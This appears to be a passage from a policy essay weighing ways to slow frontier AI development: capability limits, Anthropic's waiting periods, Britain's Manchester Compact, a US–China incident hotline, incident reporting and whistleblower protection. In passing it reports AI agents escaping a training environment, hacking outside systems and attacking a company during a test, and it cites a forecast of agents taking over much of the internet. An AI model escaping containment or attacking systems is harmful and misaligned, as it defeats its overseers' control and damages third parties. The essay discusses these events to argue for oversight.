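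The first and third drawbacks have the same source. Developers measure loss after the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, they reward the model for solving problems, writing code or completing tasks. A company that had reached the limit could stop the first stage and use its remaining computing power on the second, which would make its model more capable without changing its measured loss. Kaplan's objection therefore seems sound, but it is a reason to add other measures rather than to drop limits, and Pachocki had proposed using loss alongside other measurements.

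When two competitors publish data they usually keep secret, each gives something up and outsiders benefit. But the companies are also choosing the measure by which the world may later judge them, and scholars of capture worry about this kind of influence over standards. Independent researchers would need to test whether a proposed measure tracks dangerous abilities before any government relied on it.

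Anthropic had also restrained itself. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader pacing of the frontier. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one; the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026).

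Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much. OpenAI says its own pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, came "at a real competitive cost". These examples show that companies can slow down without an order, but not that they would do so for a year.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is aimed at governments. Prime Minister Burnham wants countries to accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and Britain will promote the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. A Politico story summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) lists American reservations,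 Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

The United States and China have talked about AI several times but have agreed on little that would slow its development. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi said that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it would not limit what either country builds.

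| Proposal | Who must consent | Who could defect | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability limits | Every frontier developer, eventually including Chinese ones | Any developer, especially with models it uses only internally | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's own 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic, if competitors pull ahead | Outside evaluators working inside the company |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments, above all the US and China | Any government that signs but does not enforce it | Independent testers, if governments give them access |
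| US–China incident hotline | Both governments | Either government, by staying silent | Mainly each side's own intelligence agencies |

OpenAI's proposal looks most promising if companies lead, because the companies setting the pace would be agreeing to slow it. But they would set their own limits, and could choose ones they did not expect to reach soon. If the government leads, it could oppose the limits or press a company for a stronger model anyway. The Pentagon already wants new models within 30 days of their release.

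The companies may need the government's help even if they agree among themselves, because competitors who jointly hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, might protect them. It lets the president approve certain voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials who approved such an agreement would gain a say in its terms, which would give them another way to enlist the companies.

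The Manchester Compact would matter most if states lead, but the two most important states have given few signs that they would accept binding limits. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both of them on board. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so even a signed compact would need national laws to enforce it. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for the United States to lead on linked national and international standards. A compact that begins with shared definitions of an incident and shared tests would fit that plan and require less of Washington.

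Limits between the United States and China would be harder to check than any of the others. Large training runs need huge data centres, which satellites can detect and inspectors could visit, and records of chip sales would help to find them. But inspectors cannot tell from outside whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or serving customers. Better software could also let a country reach the same capability with fewer chips. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls, so Beijing would have to cooperate on safety with a government that is trying to hold back China's industry. The United States might instead use the controls to bargain, as it did in the trade talks over Nvidia's H20.

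### Measures that help whoever leads

Nobody can be sure which reading is right for every decision, so the most useful reforms are those that do not depend on the answer. The last row of the table of reforms suggests combining measures that reduce company influence with measures that give officials better evidence. Together they raise restraint to at least 0.50 in all three states. Several practical measures do some of both:

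- **Compulsory incident reports.** Companies and agencies would report serious failures to a body outside both, which would publish what it safely could. Published reports make failures harder for a company to play down or an agency to hide. They may also reveal weaknesses to attackers, so some details would have to wait until developers had fixed them.
- **Testers with their own budget.** A technical body that answers to Congress as well as the president could examine models for companies' customers, courts and legislators. It would need high salaries and access to secrets, and it could still come to share the views of the people it oversees.
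- **Protection for people who report dangers.** Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees, contractors and officials need a safe way to take such warnings to a regulator or a congressional committee. Some reports will be wrong, and some may expose secrets.
- **Several independent sources of law.** State laws, liability and judicial review let one institution act when another is captured or in a hurry. The price is a set of rules that may conflict, which burdens small developers more than large ones.

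None of these measures forces a developer to stop. They make it harder to continue in ignorance or to conceal a failure, and they would supply the evidence needed for a stronger rule. A rule with a specific trigger, such as no release until an independent tester has confirmed that certain safeguards work, would restrain developers more. It would also give more power to whoever appoints the testers, so it should be combined with the other measures.

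### Whether restraint would hand the lead to China

Incident reports, whistleblower protection and better security take some staff time but hardly slow research, so the usual objection to restraint, that China will not wait, has little force against them. Better security may even help to preserve a lead, because a rival can catch up quickly by stealing a model.

Compulsory waiting periods, by contrast, would reduce a company's lead over its competitors. Suppose an American company is 180 days ahead of its closest Chinese competitor and completes two generations of models a year. If all its progress stopped during each wait, Anthropic's 14-day rule would use up 28 days of that lead a year, and the 90-day version would use up all 180. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers and older models would keep working, but it would approach these figures as AI takes over more of the research.

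According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. He supports including three chip export bills in the defence bill, among them the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The restraint he wants at home is therefore easier to maintain if Washington limits exports, and every large sale of advanced chips to Chinese developers makes it harder. Companies that want to sell chips to China and officials who want to race it unintentionally make each other's policies harder to abandon.

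His answer is weaker if the lead is small or if chip controls push China to build its own supply faster. Mowshowitz, who supports the bills as far as he knows their contents, also thinks Amodei understates the dangers of Anthropic's own strategy. By staying at the front to set an example, the company gives its competitors, including those in China, a reason to speed up.

The objection also overlooks the risk from American models themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another American company during a test. Amodei warned in September that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He has an interest in the debate, and his forecast may prove wrong. But if American models could do such damage, a longer lead over China would not prevent it, and reaching that capability sooner would leave less time to make them safe.

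A waiting period could account for the rivalry with China by having an end date. Congress could require one for a year, offer China the same terms and let the rule lapse unless inspectors confirmed that Chinese developers were also waiting. This would limit what the United States could lose, but would give opponents of the rule a reason to make talks with China fail. The reporting and testing requirements should therefore continue whether or not the talks succeed.
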